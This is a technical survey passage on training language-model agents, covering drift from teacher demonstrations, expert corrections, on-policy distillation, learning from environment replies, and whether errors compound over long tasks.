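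Text also lacks a way to return to recorded states, which MIMIC-MD depends on. A driver who takes a wrong turn can get back to the main road, but a wrong token stays in the text, so no later token can return it to a state in the recordings. An error message likewise stays in an agent's transcript after the agent has fixed the problem. The environment can return to an earlier condition, for instance when an agent leaves the wrong directory, but the agent benefits only if it recognizes the situation as familiar even though the transcript is new.

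Determinism can matter more than known dynamics. A student that memorizes a deterministic teacher's responses to a set of prompts can reproduce the whole response to any prompt in the set, because the append rule is deterministic. On a new prompt, it may fail completely. Its loss is therefore at most H times the chance of a new prompt, a bound that grows linearly with H. The same bound holds if the student doesn't know the append rule. When a tool's replies vary, however, the student can reach an unfamiliar state mid-task even if it has memorized the prompt.

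MIMIC-MD is hard to extend to students that generalize. *On the Value of Interaction* shows that a student would need to know where its predictions of the teacher's actions are certainly correct, so that it could simulate the teacher there. For linear teachers with d features, whose weights can change at every step, the researchers conjecture a loss of about d^(5/4)H^(3/2)/N, compared with dH²/N for behavior cloning. Ignoring constants, known dynamics would then help only if d is smaller than H², which is 10,000 for a task of 100 steps. Language models have no comparable way to certify their predictions.

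Recoverability is easier to apply to agents because it doesn't depend on the number of states. In a container, a competent teacher needs perhaps one extra turn to recover from a mistyped path, so μ is small and practice with a teacher's corrections should help a great deal. The teacher may have no way to recover from an email sent to the wrong customer, and then μ can be as large as the value of the whole task. The same agent can make both kinds of mistake in one session, so the worst action available to it determines μ, even if most of its mistakes are harmless.

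## Do agents trained on a teacher's demonstrations drift away from them?

The bounds on covariate shift don't show how much of it occurs in real agents. Two research groups have looked for it in software repair, and both tested their agents on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from open-source Python projects. The agent gets a codebase and a description of a bug. It searches and edits the files, runs commands and submits a patch, which counts as correct if it passes unit tests, small programs that check the code's behavior. A run can last 80 turns, so a student has many chances to reach a state its teacher never reached.

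### Measuring the drift

Lauffer, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Imitation Learning for Multi-Turn LM Agents via On-Policy Expert Corrections*, compared two students, with 7 and 32 billion parameters, with their teacher, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Both students had already learned from the teacher's recorded runs by behavior cloning. The researchers picked ten repair problems at random and generated 50 rollouts for each model. For every turn, they passed the whole history so far through an embedding model, which converts a text into 4,096 numbers so that similar texts get similar numbers. They then computed the Fréchet distance between the student's and the teacher's embeddings at that turn:

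distance = |m₁ − m₂|² + trace(C₁ + C₂ − 2(C₁C₂)^(1/2))

Here m is the average embedding of a group of rollouts, and C is the covariance matrix of the embeddings, which describes how they spread around m.

The distance dipped until about turn 10, rose sharply until turn 30 and then kept rising. The distance between random subsets of the teacher's own runs stayed very low, so ordinary variation between runs doesn't explain the increase.

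Covariate shift should produce this pattern, but the measure is crude. Each covariance matrix estimate uses ten rollouts in 4,096 dimensions, so the trend is more trustworthy than the values. Early mistakes also stay in the history, so they can keep adding to the distance after the student has corrected them. And harmless differences in phrasing can increase the distance just as mistakes do.

### Letting the teacher take over

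If unfamiliar states are the problem, the student needs examples of what the teacher would do in them. Lauffer and colleagues produce such examples with a method they call on-policy expert corrections. The student starts a repair, and the teacher takes over at a random turn between 0 and 30 and finishes it. The teacher isn't told that another model wrote the first part. The researchers keep the run only if the patch passes every test, and they mask the student's part so that the student trains only on the teacher's. In one example, the student spent 29 turns failing to find the bug. The teacher then found it and wrote a patch that solved the problem, showing the student how to recover from its own failed search.

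With DAgger, the teacher would instead give a single action in each state the student reaches. Letting the teacher finish the task produces a complete run that the unit tests can check, but DAgger's guarantee no longer applies, because the teacher determines the later states.

The 32-billion-parameter student had already trained on 2,000 demonstrations before the experiment.

| Additional training data | Problems solved |
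|---|---|
| None | 31.2% |
| 3,000 demonstrations | 36.0% |
| 961 corrections and 961 demonstrations | 39.0% |
| 961 corrections and 2,000 demonstrations | 40.0% |
| Corrections and demonstrations, without masking | 31.8% |
| Corrections and demonstrations, without removing repetitive runs | 36.4% |

The best mixture and the 3,000 demonstrations contain almost the same number of runs, so the corrections seem to be worth about 4 points, or 20 of the 500 problems. Without masking, the student also imitated its own actions, and nearly all of the improvement disappeared, although every run had ended in success. What helps, then, is seeing the teacher act in the student's states. More of the student's own behavior doesn't help. (The smaller student did equally well with and without masking.)

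Data quality mattered about as much as the corrections. Some runs passed the tests even though the agent had repeated the same command three times in a row or read files 20 times in a row. These runs made up only 3.6% of the larger student's data, but leaving them in lowered the score by 3.6 points.

The drift account also predicts that late takeovers teach more than early ones, since the student has had longer to drift. Students trained on 372 corrections from takeovers in turns 0 to 6 solved 31.0% of problems, compared with 32.4% for the same number from turns 7 to 15 and 32.6% for turns 16 to 30. The order matches the prediction, but the best and worst results differ by only eight problems.

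### Mixing teacher and student turn by turn

Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, stayed closer to the original algorithm. Before each turn, their method randomly picks the student or the teacher to act. The teacher's chance of being picked starts high and falls as training proceeds. As in DAgger, the teacher labels every state, whoever acts, and the student trains on those labels. In a variant named after AggreVaTe, a relative of DAgger, the student acts for the first part of the run and the teacher for the rest, and the teacher still labels every state.

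The researchers compared both variants with on-policy distillation, which has become a popular way to train small models. Here the student carries out the whole task alone, and the teacher computes how likely it would have been to write each of the student's tokens. The training signal for a token is

log(teacher's probability / student's probability)

If the student wrote a token with probability 0.5 and the teacher would have given it 0.05, the signal is log(0.05/0.5), or about −2.3, and training makes the token less likely. Training on this signal across the student's own outputs reduces the reverse KL divergence, which measures how much less likely those outputs are, on average, under the teacher than under the student. The student gets feedback on every token, whereas reinforcement learning with a pass-or-fail reward gives it one number for the whole run.

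On-policy distillation has a cold-start problem because an untrained student may go off course within a few turns, leaving the teacher to grade steps that can no longer complete the task. The student controls every turn, so the run never includes a recovery. The method also requires the teacher's token probabilities, so many commercial models can't be used as teachers.

The students had 4 and 8 billion parameters, the teacher had 30 billion, and 466 of the 500 test problems would run.

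| Training | 4B student | 8B student |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.2% | 7.7% |
| Reinforcement learning | 11.6% | 8.2% |
| Demonstrations only | 22.9% | 23.4% |
| On-policy distillation | 23.4% | 26.2% |
| AggreVaTe variant | 24.5% | 27.3% |
| DAgger variant | 27.3% | 29.8% |

Most of the progress comes from demonstrations. The DAgger variant adds 4.4 points for the 4B model and 6.4 for the 8B model, or about 20 and 30 problems. The cold start is visible early in training. After about 3,000 samples, the 4B student trained by on-policy distillation solved 13 of 100 test problems, compared with 20 for the DAgger student.

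The reinforcement learning figures are not a fair comparison, because that student practiced on 293 tasks while the others had 2,338. On household, shopping and search tasks, *ATOD* (Tan, Zong and colleagues, 2026) found that reinforcement learning was far behind on-policy distillation for a 0.6B student (33.2% against 67.7%) but slightly ahead for a 4B student (68.9% against 68.1%).

Li, Qiang and colleagues also measured the reverse KL divergence in states the 4B student reached on its own. When the student trained only on demonstrations, the divergence fell from about 0.27 to 0.10, then rose to about 0.126 as training continued. With either mixing method, it stayed near 0.10. The researchers attribute the rise to covariate shift, and they may well be right, but overfitting to the demonstrations would produce the same rise. An overfitted student would also diverge from the teacher in states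 the teacher reaches, at least on new problems, so measuring the divergence in those states would distinguish the two explanations.

### Outside software repair

Both repair studies used student models with at most 32 billion parameters, in containers the experimenters could reset, and the gains were a few points. Later work has tried similar methods with even smaller students in simulated households, laboratories and shops, where the agent reads and writes short texts.

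*TCOD* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a much bigger advantage for on-policy data. On ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks, a 3B student completed 32.1% of tasks after training on demonstrations and 65.7% after on-policy distillation. A 7B student completed 54.3% and 75.4%, respectively. The divergence between student and teacher grew from turn to turn, and a 1.7B student collapsed to 0.3% under on-policy distillation. It reached about 25% when the researchers started with short runs and gradually lengthened them.

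*On-Policy Distillation with Curriculum Turn-level Guidance for Multi-turn Agents* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) applied turn-by-turn mixing to the same kinds of task. Average success rose from 11.3% with plain on-policy distillation to 15.0% for a 0.6B student, and from 21.1% to 25.4% for a 4B student. However, the teacher has to withdraw during training. When it kept taking a fixed share of the turns, students completed fewer tasks as that share increased, presumably because they never learned to finish alone. In this study, plain on-policy distillation took a 1.7B student to 23.6% on familiar ALFWorld tasks. The student and teacher were about the same size and from the same family as those in the collapse that Wang, Zhang and colleagues saw, so the collapse depends on details of the training and isn't an inevitable result of drift.

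The studies differ on where in a run the gap between student and teacher is largest. Tan and colleagues found larger gaps at early turns than at late ones, while Wang, Zhang and colleagues found the opposite on the same benchmark. Tan and colleagues' explanation is that late in a run, student and teacher both continue from the student's flawed history, which can make their next steps look alike even if the student hasn't learned what to do. If so, the student can be far from anything in its demonstrations even when its measured gap to the teacher is small.

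A large gap isn't necessarily harmful, either. *Teacher-Student Gaps Are Not Enough* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) restored the same state twice, let a 1.7B student take its own action in one copy and its teacher's action in the other, and had the student continue from both. Where the two models disagreed most, the teacher's action turned failure into success in 8.8% of cases and success into failure in 10.8%. In 20.6%, the teacher could usually finish the task after its own action, but the student rarely could. DAgger's bound assumes that the teacher takes over after a mistake, but a deployed student has to continue alone, so the teacher's better action may not help it.

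On-policy methods may also help simply because they supply more labels. *Plan-Conditioned Imitation for Robust Object Retrieval under Self-Occlusion in Dense Clutter* (2026), a robotics paper, tests this more cleanly than the agent studies do. A robot trained on 111,555 labels from the teacher's runs scored 78.8%, while one trained by DAgger with the same number of labels scored 90.7%. The closest comparison for agents is from Lauffer and colleagues, whose student solved 23 more problems when trained on 961 corrections and 961 demonstrations than when trained on 2,000 demonstrations.

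### The case for plain fine-tuning

Better demonstrations have since produced much larger gains than corrections did. *SWE-Lego* (2026) reports 42.2% on SWE-bench Verified for a Qwen3-8B model trained only by supervised fine-tuning on 18,000 validated demonstrations. The same base model reached 29.8% with the DAgger variant. *From SWE-ZERO to SWE-HERO* (2026) reports 62.2% for a 32B model, also from fine-tuning alone, compared with 40.0% for the best student of Lauffer and colleagues, which came from the same model family. In *From Patches to Trajectories* (2026), training on 1,800 carefully curated demonstrations beat training on demonstrations selected only for success by up to 10.8 points.

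These comparisons show that much of what the earlier students got wrong could be fixed without any on-policy data. This fits the classical bound, which falls as the student's error rate falls. But the projects used different teachers and amounts of data, so corrections might still help a student trained on excellent demonstrations.

Another defense of fine-tuning is that the demonstrations can be changed to suit the student. In *Finetuning with Sampling*, Karan, Chen and Du (2026) start from an expert's solution and repeatedly propose rewritten versions. They discard versions that lose the correct answer or the relevant facts, and among the rest they favor those the student would have been more likely to write. Fine-tuning on the results rivaled on-policy methods in mathematics and science. The method benefits from the known dynamics of these text tasks, where a grader can check a rewritten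 proof immediately. Rewriting a command in an agent's demonstration, however, can make the environment's recorded reply wrong.

### The agent's own words or the environment's replies?

Agents' drift can't be attributed to unknown environment dynamics alone, because their own reasoning and commands are in their history too. Even a model writing a long proof, where the dynamics are known, reaches texts its teacher never wrote. Lauffer and colleagues point out that the shift can occur in both the codebase and the agent's own output, but their measure embeds the two together. Li, Qiang and colleagues don't separate them either.

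An agent's own earlier output can cause later errors. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) reports that small agents often repeat a call that has just failed, even when the error message is accurate, and traces this to the call's text being in the context. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), a manual review of failed runs found that the agent's earlier errors seemed to cause later ones in roughly 20% to 48% of failures, depending on the benchmark.

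*The Handoff Tax* (Ganz, Shpigel Nacson and colleagues, 2026) came closer to separating the effects of the text from those of the environment. A weak model began a software repair and a stronger one took over. The stronger model always received the edited files, but only sometimes the transcript.

| What the stronger model inherits | Claude pair | GPT pair |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing; it starts the task afresh | 79.2% | 83.7% |
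| Edited files only | 72.4% | 79.7% |
| Edited files and full transcript | 69.2% | 67.5% |

For the GPT models, dropping the transcript recovered 12.2 of the 16.2 points lost, which suggests that the weak model's transcript caused most of the loss. For the Claude models, it recovered only 3.2 of 10.0. These shares are rough because a transcript also contains useful discoveries. A weak model taking over from a strong one did worse without the transcript. A stronger model taking over a run also differs from a student continuing its own.

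Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026) showed in *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* that the two sources can't simply be added up. They froze agents just after a write to a database, then independently varied the message in the transcript and the contents of the database. When the write had taken effect, agents succeeded 49% of the time with a message reporting success and 38% with one reporting failure. When it hadn't, the rates were 28% and 45%. Pairing a student's transcript with a teacher's files would therefore measure how the student copes with a false record as well as any drift.

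### An experiment that would separate them

A better design keeps every transcript accurate. The student and the teacher each work on the same bug until turn 15, and the experimenters save both containers. They then write two transcripts for each container. Both include the commands that produced the container's current state and the replies to those commands, but one has reasoning in the student's words and the other in the teacher's. The student continues many times from each of the four combinations of container and reasoning style.

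If success depends mainly on whose reasoning is in the transcript, the student's own prose is the problem, but if it depends mainly on the state of the container, the student's commands and their effects are. The transcript also contains the text of those commands, so a further condition should replace the student's transcript with a short, accurate description of the student's files.

Existing tools make this feasible. *AgentBaton* (2026) rebuilds a workspace at a chosen turn by replaying the recorded commands. But few researchers do anything similar. For *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026), two reviewers checked studies of why agents fail for any that restore a working intermediate state and let the same agent continue. One reviewer found one such study, and the other found three.

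Even a large effect of the container wouldn't show that unknown dynamics are the cause, because a chess student can know every rule and still reach an unfamiliar position. To test the dynamics, the experimenters would have to vary what the student knows, for example in a simulated file system small enough to describe completely in the prompt. Some students would get both the rules and the contents of the files, others only the rules, and others neither. Apart from these descriptions, all would learn from the same demonstrations. The experimenters would first need to check that students given the full description can use it to predict replies, since a student that can't apply a rule doesn't usefully know it.

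If all three groups drifted equally fast and failed equally many tasks, knowing the dynamics would help little against drift. If the rules alone made no difference but the file contents did, the agents would have been missing the hidden state. The theory behind MIMIC-MD suggests looking for a benefit in tasks where a student that has drifted can still return to a situation its teacher demonstrated.

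## What can an agent learn from an environment that it cannot learn from its own text?

*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) argues that a language model can't learn anything new about what people want by practicing on its own text, however much it writes. The argument relies on a theorem about information, and it stops applying once a tool or a website supplies part of the text.

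### Why a model's own samples contain nothing new

In RLHF, information about people's preferences passes along a chain that ends in the reward model's scores:

preferences → comparisons → reward model → scores

The data-processing inequality covers any chain in which each link depends on the earlier ones only through the link just before it. Information about the start can get lost along the way, but no later link can add any. If I(X; Y) is the amount of information that Y gives about X, then

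I(preferences; scores) ≤ I(preferences; comparisons)

A reward model trained on 10,000 human comparisons can score a million new responses, but all the scores derive from those comparisons. The responses add no information about people, because the language model generates them from its existing weights and random numbers. Similarly, sharpening a blurred photograph may make a face easier to recognize, but it can't recover a detail the camera didn't record.

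Training a model on its own outputs still helps. Swamy and colleagues trained two models to write summaries, using the same starting model, comparisons and training algorithm for both. They trained the first directly on the comparisons. For the second, they drew 25 summaries per prompt from the model, ranked them with the reward model, and trained on the best and the worst. The second model's win rate, as judged by GPT-4o, was 10 to 12 points higher.

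Their explanation is that judging a result is often simpler than producing it. To learn what counts as success in a maze, a learner only needs to see that reaching the exit without crossing a wall is better than any other outcome. To learn the route directly, it needs evidence about the best direction in every square. Training on a simple reward model therefore narrows the search to policies that are best for some simple reward.

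The researchers tested this by making judging and producing about equally hard. The advantage of practice shrank to about one point when the summaries were only two words long. It disappeared when the reward measured word overlap with a human-written summary, since a judge that knows that summary could copy it. Both results fit the explanation, though they come from one task and fairly small models.

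### What a tool's reply adds

A tool's reply isn't part of this chain, because it depends on dynamics and a hidden state that the model doesn't have. For example, the model could not have computed the number of lines in `orders.csv` from its training data.

Some replies are more informative than others. The average amount that a reply reveals about the environment, meaning its dynamics and hidden state, is

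uncertainty about the reply − uncertainty that would remain if the agent knew the environment

If an agent considers a command equally likely to work or fail, and the command always does the same thing, running it once gives the agent one bit of information about the environment. A command that prints the result of a fair coin toss has output that is just as hard to predict, but the agent learns nothing about the environment from it, because even perfect knowledge of the environment wouldn't help predict the toss. An agent also learns nothing from running a script that adds up squares if it can do the sum itself.

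Swamy and colleagues point out that a learner with a reward model could, in principle, compute the best policy by value iteration, without sampling. This calculation requires the transition rule, which is known for text because each new token is added to the text so far. Sampling text is therefore a practical shortcut, but an agent on an unfamiliar website has to try actions to find out what they do.

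The agent learns about the environment this way, not about people. A shop's reply shows what is in the cart, but not whether the customer wanted it. Text training can also gain new information if people rate the new responses, because their ratings don't come from the old comparisons.

Swamy and colleagues predict that online training will have a larger advantage on agent tasks, where long plans are much harder to produce than to check. A larger advantage wouldn't confirm their explanation, though, because the agent's samples would also contain new information about the environment.

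### Reinforcement learning without the dynamics

The policy gradient doesn't contain the transition probabilities, and a short derivation shows why. Let θ be the model's weights, p(τ) the probability of a trajectory τ, and R(τ) its total reward. The expected reward is

J(θ) = Σ p(τ) × R(τ), summed over all trajectories

Training needs the gradient of J, which gives the direction in which to change the weights. The gradient of p equals p times the gradient of log p, so

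∇J = Σ p(τ) × R(τ) × ∇log p(τ)

This is an average over trajectories, which a trainer can estimate by running the agent. Taking the logarithm turns the product of probabilities into a sum:

log p(τ) = log ρ(h₀) + Σ log π(aₜ | hₜ) + Σ log P(oₜ₊₁ | hₜ, aₜ)

Only the middle term contains θ. The gradients of the other two are zero, which leaves

∇J = average of R(τ) × Σ ∇log π(aₜ | hₜ)

The trainer can compute everything in this average from finished runs.

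Suppose an agent looks up a customer's order either by number or by name, with equal probability. Searching by number finds the order 80% of the time, and searching by name 20%. If p is the probability of searching by number, the success rate is 0.8p + 0.2(1 − p), which rises by 0.6 per unit of p. If the agent knew the two percentages, it could compute this slope directly. Otherwise, it can estimate the slope by scoring each success by number as 1/p = 2, each success by name as −1/(1 − p) = −2, and each failure as 0. Over many runs, 40% are successes by number and 10% are successes by name, so the average score approaches 0.4 × 2 − 0.1 × 2 = 0.6, although the scoring rule doesn't use either success rate.

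Learning from an environment is noisy. A single run gives a slope estimate of 2, −2 or 0, with a variance of 1.64, so reducing the standard error to 10% of the slope takes about 456 runs. The agent's own choice between the searches contributes 1.00 of the variance, and the searches' unreliable results contribute 0.64. Training on plain text still has noise from the agent's choices, but it has no noise from unreliable results if the reward for a given text is fixed. Deterministic tools also avoid this second source of noise if every run starts from the same state, even when the agent doesn't know how they work.

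Samples also take longer to collect. In *ENVRL* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), each training step took an average of 154.6 seconds to collect runs in simulated environments and 14.3 seconds to update the policy. The collection time presumably includes the time the model spends writing its commands, so the environment accounts for only part of it.

Common training methods also need resets. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which most of the studies below use, runs the agent several times on the same task and gives each run an advantage:

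advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Training makes actions more likely if their run had a positive advantage and less likely if it had a negative one. The comparison is fair only if all the runs start from the same state, which is easy to arrange with containers but not on a live website. If every run fails, there is nothing to compare and the agent learns nothing. An agent that solves a task 2% of the time will fail all 16 runs in a group about 72% of the time.

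### Why training usually ignores the replies

An agent's transcript contains both its own tokens and the environment's. Trainers normally mask the environment's tokens, so the agent reads them but they don't count toward the training loss. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning, gives the rule as "never train on tokens the model didn't write".

The rule follows from the derivation of the policy gradient, since replies enter through P and not through π. Without the mask, training would make the model more likely to write whatever search results appeared in successful runs, although the model didn't choose them.

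Training a model to predict the environment's replies, however, teaches it what the environment tends to do after each command. The loss is the negative log probability of the reply, with no reward attached. Masking the environment's tokens removes this training signal too. In the 50,000 recorded terminal sessions that Zhang, Makhija and colleagues (2026) used for training in *Don't Mask the Environment*, about 45% of the tokens came from the environment.

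Ignoring the environment's replies during training wastes the most information when an agent usually fails. In *ECHO*, Shrivastava, Kauffmann and colleagues (2026) report that often fewer than 15% of an 8B model's attempts at terminal tasks succeeded. The failed attempts gave GRPO little training signal, but they contained many error messages, file listings and test results. The researchers supplemented the usual GRPO loss with a small loss for predicting these replies. This required no extra runs, because the model already computes the necessary probabilities when it reads the transcript.

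They tested the models on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 hard command-line tasks, with five attempts at each.

| Starting model | Before reinforcement learning | GRPO | GRPO with prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 1.57% | 2.70% | 5.17% |
| Qwen3-8B trained on about 15,000 demonstrations | 5.62% | 7.64% | 7.87% |
| Qwen3-14B | 4.27% | 5.17% | 10.79% |

The plain 8B model gained 11 successes in 445 attempts, the 14B model gained 25, and the model that had seen demonstrations gained one. But on easier tasks similar to the training tasks, prediction raised that last model's success rate from 63.5% to 73.1%. Demonstrations may already teach some of what prediction teaches, such as how a terminal responds to common commands.

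The models learned about the environment. On sessions recorded from a stronger model, the 8B model's average prediction loss per token of terminal output fell from 0.29 to 0.07 for familiar kinds of task. GRPO alone barely changed this loss, so an agent can get better at its tasks without getting better at predicting what its commands do.

Shrivastava and colleagues then removed the reward and let their best 8B model continue practicing, training it only on prediction. At best, its success rate rose by 10.0 points on Python scripting tasks and by 5.2 on a second set of terminal tasks, but fell by 3.9 on a third. They suspect that replies in the third set gave fewer clues about what to do next. In all three tests, they trained only on runs in which every command was valid, because otherwise the model mostly learned to predict its own failures.

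Behavior cloning with masked replies can make a model lose knowledge of the dynamics. Zhang, Makhija and colleagues found that models trained only on a teacher's actions became worse at predicting terminal output than they had been before training. Including the replies in the loss prevented this but made little difference to success at first. After GRPO, the 4B model trained with replies had a success rate of 7.2% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, compared with 5.6% for the version trained only on actions. The 8B model trained with replies succeeded less often on a single attempt (11.0% against 12.3%) but solved more tasks at least once in 16 attempts (27.0% against 23.6%).

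### Which parts of a reply are worth predicting

Wang and colleagues added two prediction tasks to reinforcement learning. In state prediction, the model predicts the next observation from the current one and the action. In inverse dynamics, it predicts from two consecutive observations which action led from the first to the second. The weight on both tasks starts at 0.2 and gradually falls to zero. The table gives success rates for a 1.5B model on ALFWorld's household tasks and on WebShop, a simulated online store.

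| Training | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 72.8% | 56.8% |
| GRPO with both tasks | 77.4% | 67.0% |
| State prediction only | 73.5% | 64.5% |
| Inverse dynamics only | 71.9% | 66.0% |
| Both tasks, weight never reduced | 74.2% | 62.8% |
| Both tasks, starting weight of 0.4 | 72.3% | 57.8% |

The improvement on WebShop is large, and either task alone provides most of it. The evidence from ALFWorld is weaker, because the 4.6-point gain is not much larger than the variation between training runs, and inverse dynamics alone did slightly worse than plain GRPO. A 7B model gained 2.8 points on ALFWorld and 2.5 on WebShop, both within the variation between runs.

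Doubling the starting weight removed nearly all of the benefit. The same model parameters produce both predictions and actions, so too much emphasis on one can damage the other. In the terminal experiments, Shrivastava and colleagues found that a prediction weight of 0.2, four times their usual setting, could make agents settle into commands with predictable but useless output.

Much of a web page also has nothing to do with the task. *Model What Matters* (Ran, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that training agents to predict the environment's whole replies sometimes gave worse results than plain reinforcement learning. Its method instead splits each reply into sentences or page elements, shows the model one piece at a time in place of the full reply, and measures how likely the model would then be to write its actual next response. The model is trained to predict only the pieces that best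 support that response.

*Policy and World Modeling Co-Training for Language Agents* (2026) instead changes the loss for each token from −log p to 1 − p, where p is the model's probability for the correct token. Suppose a page contains a random session number, and the model gives one of the number's tokens a probability of 0.001. The usual loss pushes hard to raise that probability, while the 1 − p loss pushes only a thousandth as hard. This makes sense because a random number is surprising but reveals nothing useful about how the site works. The drawback is that a rare but important error message also has a low probability at first, so the 1 − p loss makes the model slow to learn it too.

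The replies can also train a separate predictor, as in *ObsSpec* (2026), which uses one to speed up reinforcement learning.

### Trying actions the teacher didn't take

In *Agent Learning via Early Experience*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) collect the outcomes that demonstrations leave out, without using rewards. At each state in the demonstrations, the untrained agent proposes several alternative actions. The researchers execute each one and record the next state, which might be an error message or the wrong product page.

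They use these records in two ways. In implicit world modeling, the agent first learns to predict the next state after each action, including the teacher's, and then trains on the demonstrations. "Implicit" means that the knowledge is stored in the agent's own weights rather than in a separate world model. In self-reflection, the agent sees the results of the teacher's action and of an alternative, and writes an explanation of why the teacher's choice was better. For example, it might write that a red shirt matches the requested color but costs $30 when the budget is $20. The agent then learns to produce the explanation followed by the teacher's action.

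These are the success rates for an 8B model:

| Task | Demonstrations only | Implicit world modeling | Self-reflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | 47.3% | 58.6% | 58.2% |
| ALFWorld | 80.5% | 85.9% | 85.2% |
| WebArena-Lite (websites) | 4.9% | 8.5% | 8.5% |
| ScienceWorld (simulated experiments) | 54.7% | 57.0% | 68.0% |
| TravelPlanner (itineraries) | 17.2% | 25.0% | 32.2% |
| Tau-Bench (customer service) | 35.9% | 40.8% | 41.7% |

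Self-reflection helped most when the agent had to satisfy several constraints or plan many steps ahead. World modeling did about as well as self-reflection on WebShop and ALFWorld, where actions have fairly regular effects. Even the improved agents failed more than 90% of tasks on websites.

The extra experience can replace many demonstrations. On WebShop, an agent trained on one eighth of the demonstrations plus its own experience did better than one trained only on the full set. On ALFWorld, half were enough. In ALFWorld tests outside the training distribution, world modeling raised the 8B model's success rate from 63.3% to 78.1%, a much larger gain than on familiar tasks. This would be expected if the method reduces the harm from covariate shift, although the agent practices only one step away from the teacher's path and never sees where a series of mistakes would lead.

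To check whether the outcomes mattered, the researchers also had the model write reasons for the teacher's actions without seeing any alternatives or their results. Training on these reasons lowered the success rate from 47.3% to 25.0% on WebShop and from 80.5% to 74.2% on ALFWorld. The researchers attribute the drop to invented facts in the reasons. They also used Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) to train the model to prefer the teacher's actions to the alternatives, again without showing it the results. The success rate reached 53.1% on WebShop and 82.8% on ALFWorld before training collapsed.

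Both comparisons suggest that the environment's replies are valuable, but neither isolates their effect. The explanations written without outcomes also lacked the alternative actions, and DPO uses a different training objective. A cleaner test would keep the alternatives and the reflection procedure but replace the real replies with the model's own guesses. If the guesses worked as well, the benefit would come from comparing actions and not from new information.

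### A mixed reproduction

Ge, Fu and colleagues (2026) reimplemented world modeling in *Counterfactual Distillation* and found that its advantage was less consistent. They trained models to predict next states, then continued training with GRPO, and compared the results with GRPO alone.

| Task | Qwen 7B: GRPO | Qwen 7B: prediction, then GRPO | Llama 8B: GRPO | Llama 8B: prediction, then GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
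| WebShop | 67.45% | 61.55% | 54.95% | 51.13% |
| ALFWorld | 69.46% | 72.23% | 72.50% | 74.15% |
| ScienceWorld | 27.17% | 26.17% | 24.25% | 24.04% |
| Sokoban (box-pushing puzzles) | 58.15% | 60.15% | 60.43% | 57.32% |

Prediction helped in three of the eight comparisons and hurt in five, though some of the differences are tiny. The largest loss was on WebShop, where Zhang, Chen and colleagues had seen some of their best results. In their experiments, agents with early experience did better after GRPO than agents that had trained only on demonstrations, and agents trained with GRPO alone did worst.

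Zhang, Chen and colleagues trained on demonstrations after the prediction stage, whereas Ge and colleagues used the model's own interactions and followed prediction with GRPO. This difference is important because knowing what an action does may be of little use until the agent has also learned when to take it. No official code was available, so the procedures may also differ in other details.

Self-reflection replicated better. Ge and colleagues found that, with demonstrations included, it raised a 7B model's success on ScienceWorld from 37.33% to 40.87%. This 3.5-point gain is close to the 3.9 points in the original study for a model of the same size and family. However, the reflection data also doubled the number of training examples.

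### Solutions the agent rarely finds alone

Reinforcement learning with a pass-or-fail reward can only reinforce successes that the agent finds by chance. The environment's replies can help it find others. In Ge and colleagues' method, the agent reviews an attempt, picks the turn where it went wrong, and writes a note about what to do differently. The researchers return the environment to that turn, and the agent tries again with the note. It then trains to take the revised action without the note.

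With this method, the 7B model's single-attempt success on WebShop was about the same as with GRPO alone (66.50% against 67.45%), but the share of tasks it solved at least once in 128 attempts rose from 85.4% to 89.2%. Alternating the method with further GRPO training raised single-attempt success on Sokoban to 78.7%, compared with 70.7% for additional GRPO alone.

*Expanding LLM Agent Boundaries with Strategy-Guided Exploration* (Szot, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar effect in coding. The agent writes a strategy before acting, and during training it sometimes sees a strategy that failed earlier, along with the resulting test output. The original model solved 69% of the training problems at least once in 2,048 attempts. After training, the agent solved 73% on a single attempt, while the best standard method reached 64%. The agent also sampled its strategies more randomly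 than its actions, so the gain cannot be attributed to the test output alone.

Ge and colleagues return to an earlier turn by replaying the agent's commands, but they acknowledge that this may be impractical when the environment is highly random or keeps a record of earlier attempts. Early experience also requires returning to the same state once for each alternative action. On a live shopping site, that may be impossible, and one of the alternative actions may place an order.

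## Do an agent's errors compound over long tasks?

A task that takes 100 commands gives an agent 100 chances to make a mistake. One well-known argument concludes from this that language models must fail at long tasks, however good they are at short ones. Whether the argument is sound depends mostly on what happens after a mistake.

### The simple argument

Suppose an agent makes a mistake with probability ε at each step, and any mistake ruins the task. The agent succeeds only if it gets all H steps right, so

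probability of success = (1 − ε)^H

With a 1% error rate, it completes 90% of 10-step tasks, 37% of 100-step tasks and 0.004% of 1,000-step tasks.

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, has used this formula in talks since 2023 to argue against autoregressive language models, which write one token at a time, each based on the earlier ones. In LeCun's version, ε is the probability that a token takes the text outside the set of correct answers, and H is the answer's length in tokens. *Why We Need World Models for AGI* (2026) restates the argument and recommends systems that maintain a compact internal state and correct it with feedback from the environment.

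The formula assumes that errors are independent, so a mistake at step 5 doesn't make one at step 6 more likely. It also assumes that the error rate is the same at every step and that the agent never recovers. The quadratic bound on imitation also assumes no recovery in its worst case. None of the formula's three assumptions involves an environment. LeCun's argument is about plain text, where the dynamics are known, so if it is right, it applies to a long proof as much as to a long series of web requests.

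### What recovery does to the numbers

Now suppose an agent that has gone off track gets back on track with probability r at each step. Then

P(on track at the next step) = (1 − ε) × P(on track now) + r × P(off track now)

If an agent on track has probability ε of leaving it at each step, and an agent off track has probability r of returning, then departures and returns eventually balance, and the probability of being on track settles at r/(r + ε). With ε = 0.01 and r = 0.2, this is about 95%. The probability gets close to this value within about 20 steps, and a longer task doesn't lower it further.

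However, the agent can't recover from some errors. If one error in ten is permanent, the agent makes a permanent error about once in 1,000 steps. It has a 91% chance of avoiding one for 100 steps, and if it does, it is on track about 96% of the time. Multiplying these gives a success rate of about 87%.

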